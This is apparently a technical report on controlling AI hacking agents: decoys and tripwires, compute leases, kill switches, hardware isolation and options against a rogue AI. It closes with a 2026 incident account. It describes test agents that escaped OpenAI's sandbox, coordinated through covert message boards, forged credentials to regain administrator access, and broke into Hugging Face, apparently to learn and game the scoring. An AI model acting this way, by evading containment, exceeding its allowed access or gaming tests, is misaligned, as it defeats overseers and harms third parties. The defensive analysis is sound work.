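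In the most worrying result for tripwires, a legitimate agent lost its access. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page and used the key it found there instead. In the other two engagements with language models, one legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone, and the other ran out of time. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a client whose own AI agents work on the same network can't assume that every touch of a tripwire comes from the hacking agent.

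### Decoys that lead to a response

In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) tested decoys on larger networks of 20 to 50 machines. The Perry system runs attackers against different defences, and the team used it for 55 combinations of attacker, defence and network. Most of the attackers were fixed programs, including one modelled on the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax.

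Decoys that did nothing when touched could delay these attackers but rarely stopped them, because the attackers were fast enough to try every route. Defences that responded by restoring an affected machine to a clean copy stopped many of the attacks. One set of decoys delayed the Equifax-style attacker by 49 per cent but delayed an attacker that already knew the network by only 2.5 per cent, because the second attacker took all the real data before touching a decoy.

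A defence can react only to touches that it detects. Singer and colleagues added software that recorded programs' requests to the operating system on each machine, which made it easier to detect when an attacker used a decoy. In the Equifax-style network with decoys, two attackers achieved on average 86 and 99 per cent of their goals without the software, and 3 and 0 per cent with it. In a network modelled on a fuel pipeline company's, both attackers achieved all their goals without the software, and 60 and 40 per cent with it.

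Perry also ran an attacker that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 10 runs against each of three defences, where 88 to 92 per cent of its commands targeted decoys. Two thefts are too few to show much. If a defence had no effect and two of the 20 runs with and without it succeeded, both successes would fall in the undefended group by chance about 24 per cent of the time. Pooling the 30 defended runs lowers this to about 6 per cent.

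Newer agents are harder to distract. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) gave eight hacking agents a website with a real flaw and a decoy beside it. With no defence, the agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs. A fixed decoy reduced this to 44 runs, and one that adapted its replies reduced it to 38. An agent that touched the decoy could still go back to the real flaw.

Roh and colleagues closed that route with a router that let a visitor use the real website until it touched a decoy or sent an attack to a part of the site the defender had marked as risky. The router then sent the visitor's requests to an isolated copy. On 40 tasks with known flaws, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 real sites without the defence and 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack program that real intruders have used, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its defended runs were valid.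 On 20 new tasks, ARTEX went from 15 to none. In about half of its defended runs, ARTEX's attack still worked, but on the copy. The team did not test a router that simply blocked the visitor, so the copy may be no better than blocking.

Most of ARTEX's attacks were detectable before it touched a decoy. The most common signal was an attack on a real part of the site, in 17 of 31 valid runs on the original tasks and 11 of 20 on the new ones. The operator of a penetration test can't use that signal on the 40 machines, because the agent is supposed to attack them. The operator could use it on the issuer, the log machine and the gate, which the agent has no permission to attack.

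### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose the agent can reach 50 credentials, of which 5 are decoys, and tries 10 different ones at random. The chance that it misses every decoy is

(45/50) × (44/49) × … × (36/41) ≈ 0.31

so it touches at least one with probability 69 per cent. If it recognises and avoids four of the five, it chooses 10 from the remaining 46, only one of which is a decoy. The chance of a touch falls to 10/46, or 22 per cent.

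Adding decoys helps less if the agent can recognise them. With 15 decoys among the same 45 real credentials, the chance that the agent touches one is about 96 per cent, but it falls to 51 per cent if the agent recognises 12 of the decoys. An operator may gain more by making a few decoys convincing than by planting many poor ones.

A tripwire also has to work before the agent gets what it wants. Suppose only one real credential opens the payroll server, and the agent keeps trying credentials at random until it finds it. That credential is equally likely to come anywhere in the order relative to the five decoys, so the agent reaches payroll without an alarm one time in six. If it recognises four decoys, this rises to one in two. More generally, with *m* useful credentials and *d* unrecognised decoys,

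P(success before any touch) = m / (m + d)

For example, if an agent tries 50 credentials in random order, and five are decoys and three open payroll, it has a 3/8 chance of opening payroll before it tries a decoy. On average, it also tries 7.5 of the 45 real credentials before its first decoy, and the operator may care about each of those logins.

Real agents don't choose at random. They probably try the most promising credentials first, so a decoy labelled as an administrator's password should work better than the formula suggests, unless it looks so promising that the agent suspects a trap.

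### Recognition and warnings

Evidence on whether agents recognise decoys is mixed. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) proposed decoys designed to exploit language models' biases and limited memory. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later tested 13 fixed lures on six models. On average, the lures affected less than a fifth of the agents' first 20 steps, which the paper attributes to newer agents noticing inconsistencies and moving on. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that recognised decoys far more often when its prompt explained how to spot them.

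Human testers also took the bait about 37 per cent of the time in a Horizon3.ai study that compared them with AI attackers, according to hrbrmstr (2026) in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. The company's white paper, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), covers 10,962 decisions by 21 models and concludes that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons. Horizon3.ai sells security products, and Roh and colleagues describe the study as a questionnaire, so it is weak evidence of how often agents touch decoys during a real attack.

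The best decoys for a tripwire are those that an agent can identify only by using them. In one run, ARTEX tried a leaked administrator password and correctly called it a decoy after the login failed, but the failed login would already have set off a tripwire. It then reported another planted secret from the same file as genuine. Over 110 valid runs, ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine 30 times, whereas Opus 4.8 never submitted one in 80 runs.

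Adaptive decoys may keep an agent occupied for longer. In AgentSnare, a small model invents new files and records as the agent explores, while other software keeps them consistent. About half of the agents' tool calls went to the decoys. Across 60 pairings of four models with 15 web applications, no agent exploited the real target in three attempts. In the 40-machine test, though, decoys like these would waste testing time the client has paid for, and a single touch is enough to trigger an alarm.

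Decoys are less useful when agents can warn each other. Suppose four agents each try 10 of the 50 credentials independently, and each has a 0.31 chance of missing every decoy. The chance that at least one agent touches a decoy is then 1 − 0.31⁴, or about 99 per cent. But if one agent loses its access after using a password and records this in its notes, the other three may read them and avoid that password. To limit this, the operator can give each agent different decoys, replace decoys after they are touched, and stop the agents from reading each other's notes.

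Shared memory is easy to overlook. All of ARTEX's runs used one installation, with a database that persisted between runs. In 147 of 176 runs, the database returned records from other tasks, and in 22 of those, the records came from an earlier run against the same flaw. Excluding the affected tasks did not overturn the main results, but the experiment can't show how well the decoys would work against agents that deliberately warn each other.

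### Tripwires on effects the agent needs

A careful agent can avoid every decoy, but it can't read the payroll records unless they leave the payroll server. A tripwire that triggers when the records leave the server doesn't depend on fooling the agent.

One version of the router in *A Gingerbread House* had such a tripwire, called a secret guard, which checked each reply from the real website for the secret that the attacker was looking for. If a reply contained the secret, the guard marked the visitor as an attacker and returned the copy's answer instead. The experiment can't show how much the guard contributed, because this version also included other new rules. The guard also works only if the secret appears in a form that it can detect.

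An operator can also require an agent to complete a step before it gets something it is seeking. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that do this, including a deployment service that requires a written change record before it releases credentials. They use the text to identify the attacking model. An operator could put a similar step in front of real resources, so that an agent would have to complete it to get extra access. Requesting access that the manifest forbids would then count as touching the tripwire.

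For the 40-machine test, useful tripwires include any connection from the targets to the payroll server, any attempt to change the manifest and any request to extend the run past hour 48. The agent might try to reach each of these by an unexpected route, so each sensor should be as close as possible to what it protects. For payroll, that means putting a sensor on the server itself as well as at the gate.

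These tripwires leave less time to respond than decoys do. A decoy may give a warning several steps before any harm, but the first connection to payroll may take the data. The system therefore has to hold the connection or the reply until it has checked whether to allow it. Where it can't, decoys are still worth placing earlier on the route.

### Choosing the response

An operator can respond to a touch in several ways, and the gentlest responses leave the agent the most time.

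| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What a straying agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Almost nothing | Anything, until someone reads the log |
| Alert a person | A few minutes of attention | Up to 3,000 requests in ten minutes |
| Hold the agent's commands | A pause in that agent's work | Use programs already running on the targets |
| Revoke one agent's access | That agent's work until someone restores access | Rely on other agents that have its notes |
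| Stop all related runs | Perhaps the whole test | Only what programs already on the targets can do |

Holding an agent is often a better default than only sending an alert, because alerts didn't always lead to a prompt stop in the incidents of 2026. A ten-minute hold takes up about 0.35 per cent of a 48-hour test, and ten false alarms would take up only 100 minutes.

Harsher responses need better evidence. Suppose 1 run in 100 strays from its scope, and 69 per cent of those runs touch a decoy, while 2 per cent of well-behaved runs touch one by accident. Out of 10,000 runs, 69 straying runs and 198 well-behaved ones would touch a decoy, so only about 26 per cent of alarms would be real. If the operator cut the accidental rate to 0.1 per cent, that share would rise to 87 per cent.

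A response is worth making when

p > F / (F + L)

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *F* is the cost of responding to a false alarm and *L* is the harm that the response prevents if the alarm is real. If a hold costs £50 and would prevent £20,000 of harm, it makes sense even when only 1 alarm in 400 is real. Suppose that stopping the other three agents as well would cost £10,000 in a false alarm and prevent a further £20,000 of harm in a real one. The operator should then be at least 33 per cent sure, and a single touch gives only 26 per cent. A touch on a second tripwire, if it were independent and equally informative, would raise the probability to about 92 per cent. Touches often aren't independent, though, because one badly configured tool may set off several.

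The location of a touch matters as much as the number of touches. If an agent gains administrator rights on its tool machine, revoking that agent's access is reasonable. If something changes the log or the issuer's settings, the operator can no longer rely on the limits for any of the four agents and should stop them all.

Any response has to be applied to the agent that triggered the tripwire. Ghifiardi warns that identifying clients by network address can cut off others that share the address. In the router experiment, a visitor that changed its identity would have been treated as new, though the team did not test this. A key-bound token issued to each agent is a better identifier, at least for requests that carry one.

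A response should also be reversible where possible, since legitimate agents can take bait too. The gateway in *Optional Traps* blocked a client for 15 minutes. The router in *A Gingerbread House* never returned anyone to the real site, so a customer sent to the copy of the site by mistake would stay there. The team advises operators to keep a way to release people. Perry's response of restoring a machine to an earlier copy could erase recent orders on a live client network. An agent could also set off the tripwire on purpose to make the defence take a server down, so the response should restrict the agent's access and leave the client's machines running.

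## Withdrawing computing power and stopping the operation

Credentials, gates and tripwires limit an agent while it runs. An operator can also stop the agent by taking away its computing power, but this takes some planning because an agent usually runs in more than one place. A program that the model has already started on the tool machine can go on sending requests after the model stops. Stopping the tool machine keeps the model's commands from running, though the model can still write them.

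### Where the model runs

Who can cut off the model depends on whose computers it uses. The speeds below are rough estimates, measured from the moment someone decides to act.

| Where the model runs | Who can cut it off | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own computers | The operator | Seconds by command, minutes by pulling a cable |
| A rented cloud | The operator or the cloud company | Seconds to minutes for the operator, often longer for the company |
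| A model provider's service | The operator, by cancelling its own key, or the provider, by closing the account | Minutes, once the provider knows which account to close |
| Machines the agent has captured | The owner of each machine | Minutes, days or never |

If the operator is a criminal, only the cloud company or the model provider is likely to intervene, and it first has to notice the problem or check a complaint.

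One advantage of using a provider's service as a limit is that an agent that loses the service can't simply carry on with the same model elsewhere. The model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that the model needs to run, stay in the provider's data centre.

An agent that loses access to one model may be able to use another. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and by some estimates a single gaming graphics card can run models about as capable as the leading ones of 6 to 12 months earlier. A hacked office computer may therefore be enough to run a weaker agent. Withdrawing computing power works best when the agent needs a model that only a few companies can run.

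### Ending processes and capping use

The simplest way to stop an agent is to end its *processes*, or running programs. An agent with administrator rights on the tool machine may be able to restart them, so the command to end them should come from outside that machine, for example from the computer that hosts it as a virtual machine.

Software for stopping an agent already exists. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for a toolkit in public preview, describes a switch that ends an agent immediately and records the time and the reason. The reason may be a person's order, repeated breaches of a rate limit or a session that has run too long. The switch also rolls back any unfinished multi-step job. This makes sense for an agent that deploys software, but with a hacking agent, a rollback could send more requests to the targets and erase traces the client needs, so the operator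 should probably disable rollback. The operator should also test that the switch ends every program the agent has started, including those on other machines.

The toolkit limits requests with a *token bucket*. Each request uses one token, and the bucket refills at a steady rate. By default, an untrusted agent has a bucket of 10 tokens that refills at 5 a second, so in *t* seconds it can send at most

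10 + 5*t*

requests. Over 48 hours this comes to 864,010, almost exactly the budget in the manifest. But the agent can send 15 requests in the first second, three times the permitted rate. Such a burst could matter if machine 12 is fragile.

An operator can also cap how much the agent uses the model, by number of calls or by cost. This stops a run from going on indefinitely, but it's a weak limit on harm because programs the agent has already written can send requests without using the model.

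### Leases on computing power

A stop command works only if it arrives. A lease avoids this problem because the host computer suspends the agent at a set time unless the control plane has renewed the agent's permission to run. If the agent, a fault or an attacker cuts the connection to the control plane, the host suspends the agent when the lease expires.

The connection will also fail by accident, so the host tries to renew the lease well before it ends. If the lease lasts *L* minutes, the host tries every *r* minutes and each try fails with probability *f*, the chance that every try in one lease period fails is

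P(accidental lapse) = f^(L/r)

Suppose the host tries to renew the lease every 5 minutes and one try in ten fails. A 30-minute lease allows six tries, so it lapses by accident about once in a million lease periods, but an agent that loses contact can run for up to 30 minutes. A 10-minute lease reduces that limit to 10 minutes, but it allows only two tries and lapses by accident about once in a hundred periods.

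Lease periods overlap, because each successful renewal starts a new one. Over 48 hours the host makes 576 tries, which gives these results:

| Lease | Accidental lapses in 48 hours | Requests after contact is lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 5 | 3,000 |
| 20 minutes | About 1 in every 20 runs | 6,000 |
| 30 minutes | About 1 in every 2,000 runs | 9,000 |

When contact with an agent fails, the agent will usually keep running for nearly the maximum time. The host renews a 30-minute lease every 5 minutes, so the lease normally has between 25 and 30 minutes left at that point.

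When a lease lapses by accident, the host can suspend the agent, keep its memory and resume it after the next successful renewal. With renewal attempts every 5 minutes, the average pause is about 5.6 minutes, so five lapses would take up roughly half an hour, or 1 per cent of the test. The 10-minute lease is therefore the better choice for the 40-machine test, though five lapses would be unacceptable if each one destroyed the agent's work.

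Trying to renew a 10-minute lease every minute protects against stray failures, but not against a long outage. The formula gives one accidental lapse in ten billion periods for this schedule, but it assumes that failures are independent, and real ones tend to come together. If the control plane goes down for 12 minutes, every 10-minute lease lapses no matter how often the host tries, so surviving such an outage requires a longer lease.

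The host must count down the time left on the lease, because an agent that controls the clock could extend it. The control plane should also check conditions before renewing the lease, for example that log records are still arriving and that no tripwire alarm is waiting for a decision. A script that renews the lease whenever the host requests it will keep a straying agent running for the full 48 hours.

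### Closing the account

A provider can withdraw the model against the operator's wishes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one such case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, a handful of them successfully. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations where it judged this appropriate.

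Ten days is a long time compared with the attack itself. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one sequence, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, break in and start exploring, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings. Extracting a database took another two to six hours, plus 5 to 20 minutes of review. Even at the slow end, the two stages together took about 10.5 hours, compared with the 240 hours in ten days.

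The bans may still have helped. Some accounts may have lost access on the first day, and a partial ban could have alerted the group before Anthropic had found its other accounts. But Anthropic doesn't date the individual bans or intrusions, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the bans prevented.

The group made itself hard to recognise by telling Claude that its members worked for legitimate security firms and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Northgate's 40-machine test would involve much the same requests, so the provider could close Northgate's account by mistake. Northgate should therefore tell the provider about the test beforehand. The control plane should also hold all traffic if access to the model is suddenly lost, because programs the agent has started may still be running unsupervised.

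An account ban does little to stop a group from replacing the model. The group relied mostly on open-source testing tools, and its own software kept track of each attack and gave Claude the next task. The group could in principle connect that software to another company's model or to one it runs itself. Anthropic can see only how Claude is used, so it could not have observed such a switch.

### Isolation below the operating system

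If an agent might take over the operating system, the operator needs a control at a lower level. A *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, sits at that level, but an ordinary hypervisor shares processors and memory with the programs it confines. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a workshop paper, proposes a hypervisor that shares neither, but reports no working prototype.

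Guillotine would run the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores. The model's cores would have no electrical connection to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor's cores could pause the model's cores, read and change their memory, and switch them off. To use a network or a disk, the model would have to write a request in a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor would carry out only requests it judged reasonable. The hardware would also prevent the model's cores from running code added after startup, so a penetration tester's tools, which constantly write and run new programs, would need a separate machine.

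The design has six levels of isolation:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the normal restrictions |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs and outputs further, or logs more |
| Severed | The model can't communicate, but its memory stays available for inspection |
| Offline | The processors lose power and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so people must replace them |
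| Immolation | Fire, flooding or another physical means destroys the equipment |

Seven administrators would share control. Three could tighten the isolation, but loosening it would take five. If each administrator has an even chance of being reachable within a few minutes, the probability of reaching at least three is 99/128, or 77 per cent, and the probability of reaching at least five is 29/128, or 23 per cent. The rule also makes corruption harder, because an agent would have to win over five administrators either to loosen the isolation or to stop the others from tightening it. The hypervisor could tighten the isolation without a vote, but never loosen it.

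The hypervisor and the administrators' console would also exchange regular signals, called heartbeats. If either side stopped receiving them, the system would go offline. This works like a very short lease, with the same drawback that anyone who can interrupt the heartbeats can shut down the service. Cutting the power also erases ordinary memory, so it would be better to sever the model first if there is time to examine it.

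Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, wrote that the work was motivated by a lack of robust technical enforcement behind many AI safety policies. One of his readers objected that people can't yet secure computers against human hackers, let alone against an AI. The separate memories address part of that objection by removing many of the shared components through which information leaks. But the design relies on a detector to recognise misbehaviour, and Mickens and colleagues mostly leave open how the detector would work. Detecting misbehaviour by a hacking agent is the hard part, because the agent needs a channel to its targets and the detector would have to distinguish an authorised attack from an unauthorised one, as the relay must.

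### Chips and cables

Some hardware controls are already in use. Many processors can produce signed evidence of the software they are running, which an operator can use to check that the host is running the expected software before loading the agent. Apple's devices lock the memory that holds system code, much as Guillotine would.

Policy researchers have proposed chips that report their location, which would help governments find smuggled ones, or that stop working unless somebody renews a licence. Because the chip itself would enforce the licence, an intruder with administrator rights on the host couldn't extend it. But a chip has little information about what its calculations are for. It couldn't distinguish an agent testing machine 12 from one attacking a hospital, so someone would still have to decide when to withhold the licence.

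Physical disconnection is the simplest control and one of the most reliable. If someone pulls the cable between the tool machine and the gate, the agent can't reconnect it. The operator needs either a person nearby or a remotely controlled switch on a control network that the agent can't reach. Pulling the cable doesn't stop programs already running on the 40 targets, and it doesn't help if the tool machine has an overlooked wireless connection.

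### The order of a stop

Suppose that at hour 20 a tripwire shows that the agent has tried to reach the payroll server. An operator could stop the test in this order:

1. *Hold new actions.* The relay stops forwarding commands. This takes effect at once and is easy to reverse if the alarm is false.
2. *Cut egress.* The gate blocks all traffic from the tool machine, which stops programs there from reaching anything.
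3. *Revoke credentials.* The issuer cancels the run's tokens, and the client closes any sessions they opened. A copy of a credential on another machine then stops working too, subject to the delays in cancelling tokens.
4. *End the computation.* The host suspends the tool machine, and the operator ends the model's session with the provider.
5. *Preserve evidence.* Someone copies the tool machine's memory and disk before switching it off, and saves the logs and the provider's records.
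6. *Search for what remains.* The client checks the targets for anything the agent left there.

If the operator ends the model first because it seems to be the source of the trouble, its programs on the tool machine will keep running while the operator deals with the rest. Switching off the tool machine first would stop those programs, but it would also erase the machine's memory, which could show what the agent had done.

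Software can start the first four steps at almost the same time, and it shouldn't wait for one to succeed before trying the next. The order matters most when people carry out the stop by hand or when part of it fails, and it has exceptions. If the agent may have altered the relay or the gate, the operator should disconnect the cable immediately. If the agent was changing a system when it stopped, the client may have to repair that system before doing anything else, since a half-finished change can be worse than either the old state or the new one.

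### Time to stop and time to harm

A stop prevents a particular harm only if

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(take effect) < T(harm)

where all the times start from the moment the agent goes astray. Suppose detection takes 15 minutes, the decision 10 and the stop itself 5, which makes 30 minutes. Security companies' figures put the average time for an intruder to get from the first captured machine to a second at about 48 minutes, and the time to the first theft of data at about three days. A 30-minute stop would beat both averages. It wouldn't beat every intruder, and the agent may start with access that an outsider would need days to get.

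The inequality also shows which delay is worth reducing. In OpenAI's September incident, most of the delay came after detection, when the automatic stop failed, so faster detection would hardly have helped. No stop is fast enough for a command that deletes a database, so the relay has to hold such a command before it runs.

People may spend most of the decision time working out who is responsible. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the US research organisation RAND, participants played senior officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and proper attribution emerged as a key need. The 40-machine test has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the client's security staff notice strange traffic from machine 12, they must work out whether it comes from Northgate's agent or a real intruder. They can do this faster if the agent uses its own addresses and tokens and they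 can read the relay's log.

The operator can also settle part of the decision in advance. A simple version of Guillotine's voting rule for two organisations would let either Northgate or the client stop the test alone, but require both to agree before restarting it. A mistaken stop loses some testing time, but a long telephone call about whether to stop could do much more harm.

### What outlasts the model

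An *implant* is software left on a target machine that can keep running without the model that placed it. A simple implant may only open a way back into the machine, while a more complex one could copy files or spread. If the agent put an implant on machine 12 at hour 10, stopping the model at hour 20 does not affect the implant.

New user accounts and other changes also persist. A scheduled job may do nothing for a month and then start a program. If the agent published a software package, other people may have installed it, and removing the package from the public registry doesn't remove their copies. Copied model weights are worse, because whoever has them can run the model again on other computers. Northgate's agent never holds the weights of a provider's model, but an operator that runs a model on its own machines has to protect the weights from the agent.

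While extracting a database during the espionage campaign, Claude created a hidden user account that would let the group return. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed lasting access to other teams after the first intrusions. Closing the group's Claude accounts could not delete the hidden account, so the victim had to find and remove it.

An agent's notes are a useful place to start the search, but they aren't a reliable inventory. Claude documented the campaign in detail, yet it sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The relay's log is better evidence of which commands the agent sent, but not of what the agent's programs did on the targets. The client's before-and-after lists of accounts and login keys should therefore also cover scheduled jobs and installed programs.

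Even a good search can miss an implant. Suppose the agent left implants on 10 machines and the client has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the agent gained administrator rights on a machine, it could have altered the tools the search relies on, so it's safer to save the client's data and reinstall everything else from a clean source.

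Implants are easier to control before the agent places them. The manifest can forbid them altogether. If the client wants to test whether its staff would notice one, the relay can hold each installation until someone has recorded the machine, the file and its hash. The client then has an exact list of what to remove for every implant that went through the relay.

### When nobody can list the machines

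All these measures become much weaker if copies of an agent are running on computers around the world and nobody knows which ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice in that situation. It assumes an AI that threatens humanity or the US government, which is far beyond anything in the 40-machine test, and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

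One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single detonation produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so reaching a tenth of it would take about 150 detonations. Whether this would work is very uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse could also wreck electricity networks, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

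Shutting down the internet would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. It would also disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems, and the people fighting the AI would lose the internet too. Vermeer considered three ways to do it:

- *Stopping the largest networks from announcing routes.* The US government would need control of nearly all of these networks at once, and most are probably based abroad.
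- *Shutting down the root of the domain name system.* Nine of its 12 operators have headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names.
- *Disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables.* There are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, though satellites and private links would remain.

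None of these would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied.

The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. Some could copy themselves widely and use up the computing power it needs, and others could find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these might have a better chance than a pulse or a shutdown, but they are highly speculative. They would have to break into computers and persist there, like implants. A program independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also be hard for people to control, and giving the program an emergency off switch could give the rogue AI a way to disable it.

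Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary, and nobody can test most of it. But his reasoning about the side effects is fairly convincing, because it depends mainly on how much people rely on electricity and the internet, and much less on guesses about a future AI. He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't be effective, so governments should concentrate on prevention and plan with other countries before a crisis. He adds that if the authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a data-centre cluster or a region would be better than a nuclear pulse. To do that in time, they would need to know which data centres the AI was using and have someone at each centre authorised to switch it off.

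## What failed when agents reached real systems in 2026

The rogue AI in Vermeer's paper is hypothetical, but in 2026 AI agents under test acted on real computer systems without authorisation. The four best-known cases involve OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

OpenAI's case has by far the fullest record. OpenAI published a technical report, and Hugging Face, which its agents attacked, published a timeline. Both companies have an interest in how the story is told. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They took no payment and agreed on the questions with OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public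 information from their text. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They caught several of its errors and expect others remain.

### OpenAI's sandbox and what lay outside it

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent got a program with a known flaw and had to build an attack that retrieved a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran every agent in its own container, a restricted environment on a shared computer. The containers had no direct route to the internet, but the agents could install software through a package proxy. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it relied mostly on these outside limits to contain the agents.

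The agents got past those limits and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one underlying computer, and copied four private code repositories. According to the timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggest a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test. An earlier version, copied in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, states more firmly that the five datasets held the tests' solutions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later replaced that wording with the more cautious version.

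Wijk and colleagues read the agents' own reasoning and concluded that the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face inferred that they came to steal the answers. But within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, a check OpenAI had never set up. The agents' reasoning is better evidence of motive than the list of files they took, and it suggests that guarding the answers more closely might not have prevented the attack.

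### Four assumptions that proved false

OpenAI assumed that the package proxy would only supply software. In May, agents discovered that they could also leave messages there for other agents to read. They used a credential that OpenAI had given all of them for installing packages, and didn't need to exploit any flaw. In the first message, an agent asked for a file that was missing from its task.

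The July board also began with an agent that needed help. Its task was impossible, because nobody could exploit the program through the specified flaw. Over 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about

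(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Agents may simply talk more about hard tasks, but this fits with the earlier evidence that agents without a permitted way to stop go looking for other routes.

The second false assumption was that the proxy's renewal service would reject any credential it couldn't verify. On 26 June it accepted a forged one and returned a genuine administrator token. Because the token's signature was valid, the proxy's other checks then let the agents through. An agent used the new access to create a permanent administrator account, so cancelling the token alone would not have shut the agents out.

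OpenAI also wrongly assumed that rebuilding the proxy would make it safe again. On 5 and 6 July it took the proxy down, removed the shared credential and blocked the flaws it knew about. But the model that later drove most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the board and the unintended internet access were available. On 8 July, its agents set up a new board, putting their messages in folder names instead of files. The old board's contents were gone, but the model had probably learned to look for one. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the proxy's storage, and used it to make themselves administrators again. They could issue new credentials at will, so they didn't need an implant.

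Hugging Face made more ordinary mistakes. Its systems let settings in strangers' datasets run code. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, describes a shared credential that had mistakenly been given administrator rights over several internal clusters. Hugging Face had assumed that an attacker who took over one worker would get only that worker's limited access. It judged that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses, but that the agents could test far more routes.

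### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had three clear warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The fourth alarm came too late to prevent that intrusion.

| Date | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents were using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to do both |
| 27 June | An agent had scanned the research network, and an ExploitGym run was using the proxy as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
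| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the proxy, which had failed the night before | OpenAI rebuilt the proxy and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Someone was using the proxy's identities in an unusual way | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these warnings and failed to act on them. That is fair for May and June, but on 5 July responders acted fairly quickly. They treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired the server. The people who responded on 27 June already knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its existence or significance in early July. Agents reached an outside website again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt proxy came online.

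Any of the three warnings could have led to a stop. The first came 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, and the second 14 days before.

### From the intrusion to its recognition

The published dates differ, mostly because they mark different events. Hugging Face starts its timeline at 02:28 UTC on 9 July with an agent's activity on a computer at the hosting company Modal. OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran there to 08:30. Hugging Face recovered logs from that computer, so its earlier time is probably more accurate, and OpenAI may have listed only the first run it could confirm. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on 11 July. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their access.

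The agents were therefore inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours, which matches Hugging Face's description of roughly two and a half days. OpenAI did not end the intrusion. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, almost six days after the agents' last action, and OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July.

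OpenAI gives 20 July as the date of its first containment measures, but its detailed timeline shows staff starting to stop ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July. Both dates can be correct because stopping the runs took several steps. Between the alert and 17:37, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own research systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported that the affected family of models had been shut down by 23 July, then found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July.

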